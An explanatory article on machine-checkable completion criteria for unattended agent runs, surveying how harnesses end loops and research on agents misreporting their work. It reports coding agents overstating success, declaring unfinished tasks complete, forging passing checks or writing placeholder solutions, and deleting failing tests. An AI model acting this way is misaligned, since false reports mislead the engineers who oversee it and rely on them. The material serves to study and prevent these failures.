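# Machine-checkable completion criteria for unattended agent tasks

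## What counts as finished when nobody is watching

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it read files, run commands and call other services. Engineers now schedule agents for unattended runs, in which no person reads the output or approves the steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives nightly triage of failing tests and hourly scans for security holes in third-party code as production examples. A person watching the agent could judge whether the job is finished. In an unattended run, a program has to determine this, so it needs a completion criterion, which is a stated, testable condition on the world that must hold before the run counts as done.

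Suppose an online shop rejects orders from Oslo, where postcodes can begin with a zero. The checkout code converts the postcode to a number, which drops the zero, and the form rejects the remaining three digits. Before going to bed at eleven, an engineer gives a coding agent the bug report and tells it to fix the bug, get the fix merged and make sure it is live.

### What happens overnight

A language model on its own only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, gives the model its tools, runs its loop and controls whether the loop repeats. *What makes a harness a harness* (Macedo, 2026) defines a harness as software with four elements: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of the model's input; and some control that works even if the model doesn't follow instructions. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex CLI, both coding agents,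 meet that definition.

Each pass through the loop is called a turn. The model reads what has happened so far and replies. If the reply contains a tool call (a structured request, such as "run this command"), the harness carries out the request and adds the result to what the model reads on the next turn.

The shop's code lives in a repository, which stores every past version of the files. The agent edits a copy and records the edit as a commit, a snapshot with its own identifier. It then opens a pull request, which proposes adding the commit to the main branch, the shared version of the code. This triggers continuous integration (CI), in which a separate machine fetches the commit, builds the software and runs the tests. If the tests pass and the project's rules allow it, a person or a program merges the pull request. Many projects also call for a human reviewer, who is unavailable overnight.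 Deployment then puts the new version on the servers that customers reach, and if it causes problems, a rollback restores the old one. The bug report may have come from a work queue, a list of waiting tasks, and an overnight agent often has instructions to keep taking tasks until the queue is empty.

### Five claims

By seven in the morning, the engineer might hear any of five different claims about the bug, and a program would have to look in a different place to test each one.

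| Claim | Where the answer is | What a program can ask | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am done" | The agent's transcript | Does the last message claim completion? | Anything at all |
| "Tests pass" | The CI service | Did the tests succeed on this exact commit? | No test may use a postcode with a leading zero |
| "Merged" | The service that hosts the repository | Does the main branch contain the commit? | The next release may be on Thursday |
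| "Deployed" | The servers | Which version are they running? | The payment page may reject Oslo too |
| "Works for users" | The live shop | Does an order with postcode 0150 go through? | The fix may have broken orders from elsewhere |

None of these guarantees the next, and they can come true out of order. Some projects let a pull request merge while tests are failing. An engineer in a hurry can also patch the servers directly. Oslo can then order again, but the main branch still has the bug, and the next ordinary deployment will bring it back.

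The job determines how far down the table a run has to get. If the engineer had asked only for a patch to look at in the morning, passing tests might be enough. She asked for the fix to be merged and live, so a harness that stops at passing tests stops too early. The lower rows also take longer to test. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026), a position paper on how to specify such loops, groups tests, deployments and the reactions of real customers as "delayed field truth", which is real but slow to arrive. A loop limited to checks that finish within seconds will never catch the Oslo case.

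### How agent loops end by default

By default, a typical harness tests none of this. It stops when the agent sends a message without a tool call, regardless of what the message says.

Anthropic gives an example in the documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on the loop that powers Claude Code. The prompt asks the agent to fix the failing tests in one file. In the first turn, the model runs the tests and three fail. In the second, it reads the code. In the third, it edits the code and reruns the tests, and all three pass. The fourth turn contains only text, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now," and the loop ends.

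The claim in that example is true, but the loop ended because a reply arrived without a tool call, not because the tests passed. The loop had continued after they passed in the third turn. If the model had written the same sentence after the second turn, without editing anything, the default rule would still have ended the loop and the result would have had the same label. Anthropic defines the result type `success` as Claude having finished the task normally, and the SDK reserves its error types for turn limits, spending limits, crashes and output in the wrong format.

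OpenAI's Agents SDK follows much the same rule, ending its loop once the model returns a final output. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the convention to robots, where a response with no tool call ends a physical task and the closing text reports how it went.

*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026), a September preprint, examines how 17 agent frameworks (kits for building agents) decide whether to continue the loop after a turn, and where the signal for that decision comes from. In 13 of them, the signal comes from the model. In three, framework code computes the decision, though one of these, Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, only counts iterations and stops after five unless the developer sets another number. The survey leaves the last, CrewAI, unclassified because its documentation gives an iteration cap but no rule for normal completion.

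Wang and colleagues chose the frameworks for coverage rather than at random and relied mainly on documentation. Defaults also change. The result of 13 out of 17 is therefore evidence that the practice is common, but weak evidence of what share of agents in use behave this way. The researchers also read the source code of five other programs that ship inside real products, including Home Assistant (home automation) and OpenHands (a coding agent). All five use the presence or absence of tool calls, and three add a cap.

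The signals fall into a handful of types.

| Signal | Example | What the harness observes | Evidence about the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text without a tool call | Claude Agent SDK, OpenAI Agents SDK | The shape of the model's reply | No |
| A fixed phrase in the text | CAMEL | Words the model wrote | No |
| A dedicated completion tool | smolagents, Google ADK | A call the model made | No |
| Typed runtime state | LlamaIndex, Dify | An event or value in the program | Sometimes |
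| A hard limit | Semantic Kernel | A counter | No |
| A hybrid | OpenHands: a text reply, or 500 iterations | Several of the above | Only if one of its parts is |

Typed runtime state means that the program keeps structured values about the run, and its own code reads them to decide whether to continue. This is the only type that can carry evidence about the world, but it doesn't always do so. A developer can write a step that queries the hosting service and issues the stop event only when the main branch contains the commit. But if the developer lets the model fill in a field called `finished` and has the loop read that, the program is still relying on the model's claim that the task is done.

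A hard limit guarantees that an agent's loop will stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026), a study of agents caught in endless loops, lists the usual ones: maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits. Wang and colleagues point out that the study does not count an exit that depends on the model as a bound, since the model may never take it. They describe a hard limit as a backstop, not as evidence of completion. Many frameworks combine the two, which ensures that the loop stops, but the harness still has no evidence that the task is complete.

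A more elaborate hybrid is the coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026). Its run can end in four ways: the agent calls a completion tool with a status of success or failure, it replies in text with no tool call and no error, it fails three times in a row to recover from an error, or it reaches an iteration cap. If the agent signals completion while items on its task list are still open, the harness prompts it to deal with them first. This should catch steps the agent wrote down and forgot, but the run can still end without a step that never got onto the list, such as checking the live site.

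Wang and colleagues describe a run in which an agent declared its task done too early. The task, a telecoms problem from the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, required a connection of at least 200 Mbps. The measured speed was 27.5 Mbps when the agent called the tool that signals completion. The harness then ended the run without checking the speed, although it was recorded in the simulated environment. This is a false completion, meaning a run that ends with a claim of success although the task's condition does not hold.

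A harness can record an unfinished task as finished. In the version of OpenHands that Wang and colleagues read in August 2026, a reply with text and no tool call sets the run's status to `FINISHED`, which the code defines as having completed the current task. Another part of the program uses a separate status, `STUCK`, but when an agent stops halfway through a task to comment on something, the harness logs the run as finished.

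### Criterion, instruction, budget

An instruction such as "Do not stop until the fix is live" does not work as a completion criterion, however firmly it is worded. The model may or may not follow it, and the harness has no way to check whether it did.

A completion criterion for the Oslo bug would require that the main branch contain the fix, the servers run a version that includes it, and a trial order with postcode 0150 go through. Each condition has a check, a procedure that tests it and returns the result to the harness. Together the checks form a gate, and the harness does not mark the run as done until they all pass, whatever the model writes.

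A budget is a limit on turns, attempts, time, tokens or money. "Work on this for up to three hours" sets a time to give up but doesn't define when the work is finished. Anthropic's SDK sets no limit on turns or spending unless the developer does. Anthropic recommends setting a budget for production agents and warns that open-ended prompts such as "improve this codebase" can run long. Adding a budget to that prompt still wouldn't give it a completion criterion, because there is no state of the codebase that a program could check for to decide that it had been improved.

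The same distinction applies to tasks that change nothing, such as answering a question. *AgentLoop* (2026), which covers agents that use tools to answer requests, argues that existing loops have no explicit signal of task completion. Its loop lists the pieces of information a request requires and tracks which of them have enough evidence. Before stopping, the loop must explicitly identify any piece still missing. A model helps judge the evidence, so this test is less objective than checking a server's version number, but unlike a turn limit, it is still a condition on the answer.

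### The ways a run can end

With a criterion in place, a run has five possible endings:

- Done: the completion criterion holds, and the harness has the check results to show it.
- Stalled: the work has stopped moving. The same error keeps coming back, or the pull request is waiting for the sleeping reviewer. The run records that it did not finish, and why.
- Judged impossible: more attempts would not help. The agent lacks the credentials it needs, or the bug turns out to sit in the payment company's software.
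- Budget exhausted: the run has reached one of its limits.
- Rolled back: the change went live and caused trouble, and a person or a program restored the old version.

A run succeeds only when its checks pass, because no other ending requires that the thing the engineer wanted is true. A rollback may leave the shop in good order, but people in Oslo still cannot buy anything. Correctly reporting that a task is impossible may save a night's spending, but the bug is still there. When the budget runs out, the last permitted turn might have completed the work, so the harness can run the checks once more. If they pass, the run counts as a success even though the budget is spent.

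Other lists divide the terminal states slightly differently. Macedo's has success, no-op, blocked, stalled and exhausted, and never counts an error or a spent budget as success. A no-op is a run that finds nothing to do, say because a colleague fixed the postcode bug at midnight. It can count as done, provided the checks pass, because a criterion concerns the state of the shop, regardless of who produced it. Macedo also reviewed a public library of fifty loop designs by hand and found that 74 percent name their terminal states. Roitman's model loop can succeed only by passing a verifier, and it hands every other ending to a person. Neither list includes rollback, which a run needs as soon as it can affect a live system.

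Roitman also writes that a well-designed escalation, in which the agent hands over before it causes harm, is a success. That seems fair as a judgment of the agent's conduct, but "success" is a poor log entry for it. If the agent sensibly gave up at two in the morning and the engineer sees the status "success" at seven, the engineer will wrongly tell customer support that Oslo can order again.

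## How often agents claim success they have not achieved

Many agent loops stop when the agent reports success, so an engineer needs to know how often that report is wrong. Several preprints from 2026 give percentages, but they measure different things.

Suppose the online shop gives a coding agent 100 bugs to fix. The agent fixes 80 and reports success on all 80. It fails to fix the other 20 but reports success on ten of them. A weaker agent fixes only 20 bugs and also reports success on half of its failures.

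| | Agent that fixes 80 | Agent that fixes 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all reports that falsely claim success | 10% | 40% |
| Share of failed runs that end in a success claim | 50% | 50% |
| Share of success claims that are false | 11% | 67% |

The two agents are equally likely to admit a failure, but an engineer who reads "fixed" in the morning can usually believe the stronger agent and should doubt the weaker one. She needs the bottom row, which depends on both how hard the tasks are and how the agent reports.

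### Reports from real coding sessions

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the top row. It checked 435 reports that coding agents wrote about their own work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37.24 percent). Of those, 62 contained one such claim and 57 contained three or more.

The reports come from SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each session that contained any. They removed 16 reports that fell outside the study's scope and 16 for which they could not decide. One author compared the claims in each report with the records of what the agent had done, and another verified the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or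 it clearly overstated what they showed. The lack of a test did not by itself make a claim unfaithful.

Unfaithful reporting is a wider category than false completion. A report that miscounts the open items on a to-do list is unfaithful even if the agent finished the job. The researchers examined a separate set of 339 claims that developers had challenged and agents had then admitted were inaccurate or unsupported. Of these, 235 (69.3 percent) overstated success. The most common problem, with 110 claims, was calling something complete when a required part was missing. In another 71, the agent promised behavior under a condition that the code did not handle, and in 56 it treated an intermediate result as proof that the whole thing worked.

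Multiplying 37 percent by 69 percent, which gives about a quarter, is not a sound way to estimate the share of reports that overstate success. The 69 percent is a share of claims, not reports, and it covers only claims that somebody noticed and the agent conceded. A developer may well notice a fix that doesn't work sooner than a wrong explanation of why a fix works.

The 37 percent figure also has selection effects. Developers had to opt in to logging, and their code was public, so the sample leans towards early adopters and contains no proprietary company code. Two other features probably lower the figure. When evidence for a claim was missing, the researchers left the claim unresolved but kept the report in the total. Abandoned sessions may also leave no logs, which would exclude some of the worst failures. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their 435 reports, not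 as an estimate for the whole collection or for coding agents in general.

The agents that made false claims had often done real work. In one session, a user reported errors about missing database tables. The agent added calls to create the tables and wrote that the tables would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The routine the agent relied on was discarding every block of database commands because each began with a comment. In another session, the agent pushed finished work to a branch that the pull request did not track.

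In the database case, the user exposed the error by restarting the server, but an unattended run has no user to start sorting out such a problem. Across 286 disputed cases, sorting out the problem took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user (median three) and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median 5.6).

The disputed claims come from a larger study, so the two are not independent evidence. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. They used a language model to extract episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent, and a second pass to discard those that the conversation did not support. In 22.58 percent of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent misreported the status of its own work.

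Inaccurate reporting was at least part of the problem in a little over a fifth of developers' complaints, a share that does not correspond to any row in the table. That is roughly 3,640 episodes, or one for every six sessions. The true number of inaccurate reports must be higher, because some developers fix the code without complaining or never notice the problem.

Tang and colleagues also found that misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. This is weak evidence that agents' reports became less reliable. Complaints of all kinds became rarer per user message over the same period, so a growing share need not mean more misreporting. Command-line sessions also came mostly from the later months, and misreporting was more common in them than in code editors (26.66 against 20.36 percent). When they analyzed the two settings separately, the rise was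 not statistically significant in either.

Agents rarely corrected themselves. Of the 1,504 episodes of all types where the conversation shows a resolution, the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 2.99 percent and after the developer pushed back in 91.49 percent. The method exaggerates this contrast, since an error that the agent caught before anyone objected would not have been counted as an episode. Even so, most of the recorded repairs depended on a developer who would not be available during an overnight run.

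### Benchmarks with an independent grader

Benchmarks can reveal false claims of success because a grader checks the result after each run. The best count of such claims comes from *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compares models in different harnesses. The researchers tested the model Kimi K3 in the openJiuwen harness on 63 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4 and read all 45 failures. In 35 of those failures, the agent ended the run with a final report, and in all 35 reports it claimed to have verified every specified requirement.

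Of the failed runs, 78 percent ended in a success claim. At least 66 percent of all success claims were false. The pairing solved 18 tasks, and if all 18 of those runs also ended in a success claim, 35 of the 53 claims were false. If fewer did, the false share was higher.

Most teams will probably see a different figure, because the count covers one model in one harness, with one counted run per task, and the tasks were hard. GPT-6 Astra in a harness called PI solved 38 of the same 63 tasks, so even if it claimed success after failures just as often, a much smaller share of its claims would be false.

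*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks, with a limit of 90 minutes per task. Its grader awards partial credit between 0 and 1 and counts a task as solved at 0.95. In 124 runs, the agent stopped on its own without having solved the task. The paper counts only 14 of these as "false finishes", those in which the agent had earned at least 0.75.

All 124 agents stopped with the task unsolved, and the threshold separates the 14 (11 percent) that nearly finished from those that stopped much earlier. The 11 percent is not the rate of false success claims, because the threshold doesn't take into account what the agents wrote. An agent that stopped at 0.11 might have admitted failure or claimed success. Seven of the 14 come from a single task, on which seven different models stopped at scores between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left.

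Running out of time was far more common, accounting for 518 of 660 unsolved runs (79 percent), compared with 19 percent for voluntary exits. (Other totals in the paper imply 732 unsolved runs, which would make voluntary exits 17 percent.) On Terminal-Bench 4, where agents had up to eight hours, most of the Kimi failures ended in a report instead. The models and tasks also differ, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap. But an agent that the harness cuts off cannot make a false closing claim, so a shorter time limit can lower the share of failures that end in one without making the agent's reports more accurate.

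*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with labels marking where each run first went wrong. It reports a higher figure for the first two fields, where 84.1 percent of failed runs ended on a step that looked correct by itself. This is not the share that ended in a success claim. A step counted as an error only if it was a decision that changed something, so a failed run that ended by harmlessly reading a file would have ended on a correct step. The figure shows that the last step is a poor guide to whether a run failed.

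Rahman and colleagues also found agents that faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. This happened most often in open-ended, science-style tasks without an automatic check. This deliberate gaming is a different problem from an agent that mistakenly relies on its own tests.

Software studies could copy a measurement used in robotics. In *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), agents performed 30 manipulation tasks, such as inserting a graphics card, and decided for themselves when to declare each task complete. A separate program then judged success from the recorded movements, without showing the agent its verdict. Researchers can therefore calculate both the share of completion claims that are false and the share of failed attempts that end in a claim. *RUIBench* reports that agents frequently declared success despite visible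 failures, and that checking each action did not guarantee that the whole task was complete. Robot agents have to judge results through cameras and sensors, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of agents that can query a server.

### Progress reports during a run

An agent can also misjudge its progress while it is still working on a task. Wang and colleagues tested this on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench. They told agents to end each message to the customer with one of four labels: still gathering information, ready to act, changes made but work remaining, or completed. They then compared each label with the state of the simulated environment.

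Four of the eleven models that ran the full set of telecoms tasks usually left the label out. Among those that supplied it, accuracy depended heavily on the stage of the task. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 were right at least 90 percent of the time before acting and 87 to 89 percent of the time after completion, but only 6 to 12 percent of the time in between. For the five models that were least accurate mid-task, 82 to 90 percent of the wrong labels at that point named a stage that the task had already passed, and the rest claimed completion too early.

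Some of the newest models had the opposite weakness. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra (after the researchers removed the formatting it wrapped around its labels) were 74 to 100 percent accurate mid-task but only 48 to 64 percent accurate once the task was complete. When they were wrong about a completed task, they always named an earlier stage. The wording may partly explain this, because some tasks end with a transfer to a human, and a model might reasonably not describe a customer's problem as completed when it has just passed the problem on.

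A harness that waits for the agent to declare completion can also keep a finished unattended job open. In a separate experiment with 12 scripted scenarios and eight models, Wang and colleagues made the end of each run depend on a completion marker. Premature markers caused 1.6 percent of the runs to stop, and missing markers caused 22.7 percent to stop.

### Why agents stop too soon

The best-supported explanation is that agents rely on checks narrower than the claims they make. In a typical case from the study by Yang and colleagues, an agent rebuilt a plugin and tested it against a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The user tried it at once and it hung. The plugin really had passed the test, but the test had not involved the services that the plugin had to work with.

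The Kimi failures support the same conclusion. None of the harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4 shows the agent the grader's acceptance test, so each agent has to build its own. One task was to design a game-console chip whose video output matched a hidden reference pixel by pixel. Kimi wrote its own model of the console and fixed real defects until the chip's output nearly matched the model's. It then removed the last differences by comparing frame 60 from its model with frame 40 from the chip, and reported pixel-perfect output. The grader found 123 wrong pixels out of 61,440. In another harness, Kimi fixed the remaining defect and passed.

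Asking an agent to check again does not help much if it consults the same evidence. The openJiuwen harness prompts the model to recheck every requirement before finishing, and did so on 54 of the 63 tasks. The prompt led to extra testing, but it did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs of runs that Li and colleagues examined. On the console task, Kimi spent seven more turns repeating its flawed comparison.

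Rahman and colleagues' results fit this explanation too. Software-engineering agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases, yet solved the task 72 percent of the time. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19 percent of tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to the environment, since failing tests and error messages can reveal mistakes that an agent's reasoning misses. The tasks in the two fields also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, but it suggests that good outside checks can matter more than an agent's ability to notice its own mistakes.

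Another explanation is lenient self-assessment, in which the agent sees signs of trouble and excuses them. This happened in three of the 35 false reports from Kimi. In each, the agent noticed a discrepancy and blamed something other than its own work, such as a defect in its test setup, and the grader failed the work on that same point. In most of the 35 runs, however, the agent's own checks had found no problem to excuse. The near-complete exits in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* are harder to interpret. The researchers conclude that agents systematically overestimate completion, but most of the credit in that benchmark depends on hidden tests, so an agent may have stopped because everything it could see was working. The newest models are also reluctant to label finished tasks as completed, which is evidence against a general bias towards claiming success.

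An obstacle can also prompt a false claim. In scripted scenarios with the task still unfinished, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed and told it that another system would handle the remaining step. The rate of false completion claims across nine models rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent. Because they made both changes together, the result does not show how much the missing tool contributed. A model told that another system will handle the last step may mean only that its own part is complete. A harness that treats "completed" as referring to the whole job will still wrongly record the job as finished.

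Another proposed cause is the length of the run. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context, and Anthropic has observed agents wrapping up early when the context is long. This cannot explain most of the Kimi failures, because harnesses compress the context when it grows too large, and openJiuwen did this on only one of the 63 tasks. A model could still start to hurry before that point, so a milder effect is possible. Rahman and colleagues found that mistakes in checking the work or declaring it done cluster late in a run, but that is when agents do those things anyway. A proper test would give agents the same task with different amounts of earlier text.

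Tang and colleagues hypothesize that training rewards the appearance of success, but this explanation has the least direct support. Developers of AI models can easily score whether code passes its tests, and people or models that grade answers may prefer those that sound complete, whereas honest reporting is harder to score. The closest evidence comes from a related problem in Qwen-AgentWorld, cited by Yang and colleagues, where a model that learned to simulate an agent's environment began adding assurances of success to its output. Its scores from a judging model rose, but its predictions became no more accurate. This shows that training can produce the behavior when the judging model scores such assurances too highly, but not that training explains the false reports of today's coding agents. Yang and colleagues propose scoring an agent's report separately from its task, so that the agent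 gets credit for accurately reporting a failure, but they have not tested whether training on such a score would change what agents claim.

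## What a completion criterion must contain

Li and colleagues conclude from Kimi's 35 false reports on Terminal-Bench 4 that checking cannot substitute for supplying the criterion, which someone has to write before the run begins.

Claude Code and Codex both have a `/goal` command, which keeps the agent working until a stated condition holds. Anthropic suggests that the condition have three parts: one measurable end state, the check that should prove it, and any constraints on what must not change. OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* adds the files and tools the agent may use, a rule for choosing the next attempt, and a point at which to stop and report a blocker. It gives "Improve performance" as an example of a weak goal, and a stronger version that requires 95 percent of requests to finish within 120 milliseconds on the checkout benchmark, with the correctness tests still passing. An agent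 that reduces the 95th-percentile time from 180 to 135 milliseconds has made progress but has not met the stronger goal.

Neither list has a separate entry for which copy of the software the check must examine or how recent the result must be. Leaving out the first can be enough to produce a false completion. *Math Foundation Formalization Agent* (2026) describes an agent that turns mathematics into code a computer can verify. In early trials, the agent generated a test file, compiled it successfully and wrongly concluded that the original task was complete. The researchers now accept a successful compilation only for the file that the task names.

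### From a vague request to a contract

Suppose the engineer at the online shop next asks an agent to "upgrade the logging library everywhere". The shop runs on 14 services, each with its own repository, and all of them use the library to record orders and errors. A contract for the night might look like this:

```yaml
goal: every shop service logs through version 3 of the logging library
applies_to: the 14 repositories in services.txt as of 23:00, main branch
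end_state:
  - the installed libraries include version 3 and no older copy
  - the build succeeds and all tests pass
  - a trial error from each service reaches the log store with its order number
source_of_truth: package manager, CI service and log store, queried by the harness
freshness: every result comes from the latest commit, after the last edit
must_not_change:
  - the names of the tests, or the number that run
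  - the log fields that the overnight alerts read
if_a_check_cannot_run: not done; retry twice, then stop and name the check
```

The `goal` line lets a person check whether all the other lines could be true while the goal is still unmet. No program tests the `goal` line itself.

The `applies_to` line replaces the word "everywhere", which a program cannot check. Agents often finish only part of an upgrade. *Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten pairings of model and harness on 203 real upgrades that break existing code. The best pairing, GPT-5.5 in Copilot CLI, solved 100. The most common problem was an incomplete migration, found in 460 of the 1,262 failed runs (36.5 percent). Language models labelled the problems, and their labels agreed only moderately, so the share is approximate. In one task, a library had switched to a larger number type for its identifiers. Two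 agents updated the code that calls the library but left a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type.

Fixing the list of services at 23:00 prevents the agent from finishing early by shortening the list. It also keeps the job from growing if a colleague adds a service at 02:00.

The first item under `end_state` refers to installed libraries because a project's declaration file records only the project's own requirements. Other libraries have their own dependencies, and the package manager decides which versions to install. An old copy of the logging library can therefore remain installed after every declaration file has been updated. *RepoRescue* (2026), a study of agents repairing outdated repositories, warns that the hard break may be in a dormant dependency of a dependency. *MigrationBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which asks agents to move projects from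 Java 8 to Java 17, reads versions from the package manager's resolved list for this reason. It also inspects the compiled files to confirm that the compiler used Java 17.

The same benchmark shows how much the end state matters. Its minimal criterion requires a successful build on Java 17 with the tests intact, and its maximal one also requires the latest major version of every dependency. A basic agent met the minimal criterion on 71.67 percent of 300 projects and the maximal one on about 15 percent. The researchers attribute the gap to the difficulty of upgrading dependencies, but the agent's instructions did not mention dependencies and told it to stop once the build command succeeded. A version whose instructions covered dependencies reached 53.33 percent on the maximal criterion. Much of the gap therefore seems to come from giving the agent one criterion and grading it on another.

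For a logging upgrade, the contract has the harness start each service, trigger an error and look for it in the log store, because many test suites never check the logs. Those tests could pass even if a renamed setting silenced every error message while the shop continued to take orders. Luo and colleagues cite an automated upgrade at Spotify that passed the existing safety checks in 2026 but failed after deployment, affecting users.

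Before relying on a check, the engineer should find out whether it can fail. Luo and colleagues admitted a task to their benchmark only if four conditions held:

- The original code passes.
- With the new library and new tests but no repair, the code fails.
- With the new library, the new tests and the developer's repair, it passes.
- With the new tests and the repair but the old library, it fails.

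The last condition removes tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading anything. This and earlier filters left only 203 of 4,660 candidates in the benchmark. By the same standard, the log-store check cannot prove an upgrade, because a trial error from the old library would also arrive. The check can only detect damage, so the contract also needs the line about versions.

The `source_of_truth` line lists the places the harness checks, which do not include the agent's report. The `freshness` line is needed because a CI result applies to a single commit. If the agent edits the code after the tests pass, the result doesn't cover the code the shop will run. Similarly, an error left in the log store by an earlier attempt could satisfy the check. The harness can prevent this by putting a new random number in each trial error.

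Under `must_not_change`, the contract uses two rules from MigrationBench. The names of the tests must match before and after, and the number of tests that run must not fall. Without such rules, an agent can make a test suite pass by deleting failing tests. *FreshBrew* (2025), another benchmark of Java upgrades, has a looser rule that requires the original tests to pass and the share of code they execute to stay within five percentage points of where it started. These rules can also reject good work. In 39 of the 203 upgrades that Luo and colleagues collected, the developers themselves removed tests, often because the upgrade had made them obsolete. An agent with a good reason to break the contract's rules has to leave the decision to the engineer.

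The last line covers a check that produces no result, perhaps because the log store is down. If a benchmark cannot run, OpenAI's guide requires Codex to report a blocker instead of declaring success. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026), which sets rules for grading agents, also withholds credit for a criterion that the grader cannot verify, and requires a note on what is wrong with the criterion. The engineer can use that note in the morning to decide what to fix. If the log store was down, she can rerun the check. If `services.txt` contains a repository that somebody deleted last year, she must correct the contract before any agent can satisfy it.

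A program can catch some of these faults before any work starts. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) describes a system for machine-learning experiments in which each contract names a run identifier, the files the run must produce, and any measurements with their permitted ranges. A first gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD". A second gate queries the experiment database after the run, and verification fails if the database is unreachable.

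Chen compared three setups on eight tasks. With prompts alone, the agent claimed success on all eight but had verifiable evidence for none. With only the second gate, two of the eight failed verification. With both gates, seven passed and the first gate blocked one. The sample is small, and Chen designed the tasks. Logging evidence was also optional in the prompt-only setup, so an agent that did the work without recording it would still have counted as falsely claiming success. The experiment illustrates how to reject a bad contract early, but it cannot show how often the method works.

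### The No-False-Success theorem

*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) states precisely what passing every check in a contract proves for a system called Autopilot. A language model first turns the goal into a plan in which each step has a check that a program can run. A scheduler then repeatedly starts a fresh agent session, which reads the saved plan, does one piece of work and runs the check for that step. The run ends as `DONE` when the checks on every step have passed, or as a stall if the agent cannot pass one within the allowed attempts.

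Let G be the goal, and let g₁ to gₙ be the conditions that the steps are meant to establish. The result of the check on step i is cᵢ, and ⇒ means "implies". The theorem has three assumptions:

- Soundness: cᵢ = pass ⇒ gᵢ. If a check passes, its condition is true.
- Enforcement: `DONE` ⇒ c₁, c₂, …, cₙ all ran and passed. The model has no other way to end the run as a success.
- Coverage: (g₁ and g₂ and … and gₙ) ⇒ G. If all the conditions are true, so is the goal.

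It follows that `DONE` ⇒ G. Suppose a run ends as `DONE`. By enforcement, every check on the path to `DONE` ran and passed. By soundness, every condition from g₁ to gₙ is therefore true. By coverage, the goal G is true. The proof does not depend on the agent's confidence, so an agent that is confident but wrong cannot break the guarantee.

Soundness requires only that a check never pass when its condition is false. The check may still fail when the condition is true. Such a false reject can stall a finished task, but it cannot produce a false completion.

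The proof also doesn't account for changes made after a check passes. A check on the second step might pass, and the agent might then break the same condition while working on the fifth. All the checks would have passed, but one of the conditions would no longer be true. A harness can catch this by rerunning every check on the final version, as the `freshness` line of the logging contract requires.

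### Why coverage carries the weight

A programmer can confirm enforcement by reading the harness's code. Soundness is easy to achieve by limiting each condition to what its check tests. In the Oslo case, running the tests is a sound check of the condition "the tests pass". But that condition doesn't imply that people in Oslo can order, so coverage fails. If the engineer instead calls the condition "Oslo postcodes work", coverage improves, but the check is no longer sound, because the tests may never use an Oslo postcode. The gap between the tests and the goal is the same under both descriptions, and the choice of description only determines whether it appears as a failure of coverage or of soundness.

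Deng's early trials produced three genuine false completions in 84 runs with several models, all caused by failures of coverage. All three occurred in Autopilot with the weakest model, while an ordinary agent loop using the same model had none. In each case, the model had written a bad plan, and the agent then satisfied it.

One goal was a program called `hello.py` with a passing test. The plan listed the file as `hellopy.py` and included checks that it existed, was executable and ran, but no check for the test. Another goal was a calculator that evaluates arithmetic expressions and rejects malicious input. The plan specified a function that adds two integers, and the agent wrote one. Deng also describes a goal for a program that rejects five kinds of dangerous file path. The plan reduced these to a single check that the program raised an error, which the agent passed with one line of code.

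Deng responded with an audit that compares the plan with the goal before any work begins. A short script checks that the plan contains each Python filename in the goal and, if the goal mentions tests or rejecting bad input, words related to those requirements. If the script finds nothing wrong, a language model compares the two texts. When Deng reran seven tasks with the weakest model, the script alone blocked six of them. The false completions disappeared, but so did the two correct completions that the model had previously produced.

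The script only compares words, so it does not establish that the checks imply the goal. It also searches the step descriptions, so a file that appears in a description but in no check will satisfy it. The language model can catch subtler omissions, but Deng does not count its verdict as part of the guarantee.

### What the large experiment measured

Deng then compared Autopilot with two other systems. Reflexion has an agent reflect on its failures and try again. StateFlow moves an agent through a series of states, much as Autopilot does, but can declare success without running a check. The experiment used 20 small programming tasks with hidden traps and 50 real bug reports from the benchmark SWE-bench Lite. Each system attempted each task five times with each of three models, for a total of 3,150 runs. Each run had a ten-minute limit, and a separate grader judged the work.

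| Outcome of 1,050 runs | Autopilot | Reflexion | StateFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and declared done | 80 | 92 | 293 |
| Unfinished but declared done | 10 (0.95%) | 85 (8.10%) | 263 (25.05%) |
| Finished but not declared done | 32 | 199 | 6 |
| Unfinished and not declared done | 928 | 674 | 488 |
| Share of "done" claims that are false | 11% | 48% | 47% |

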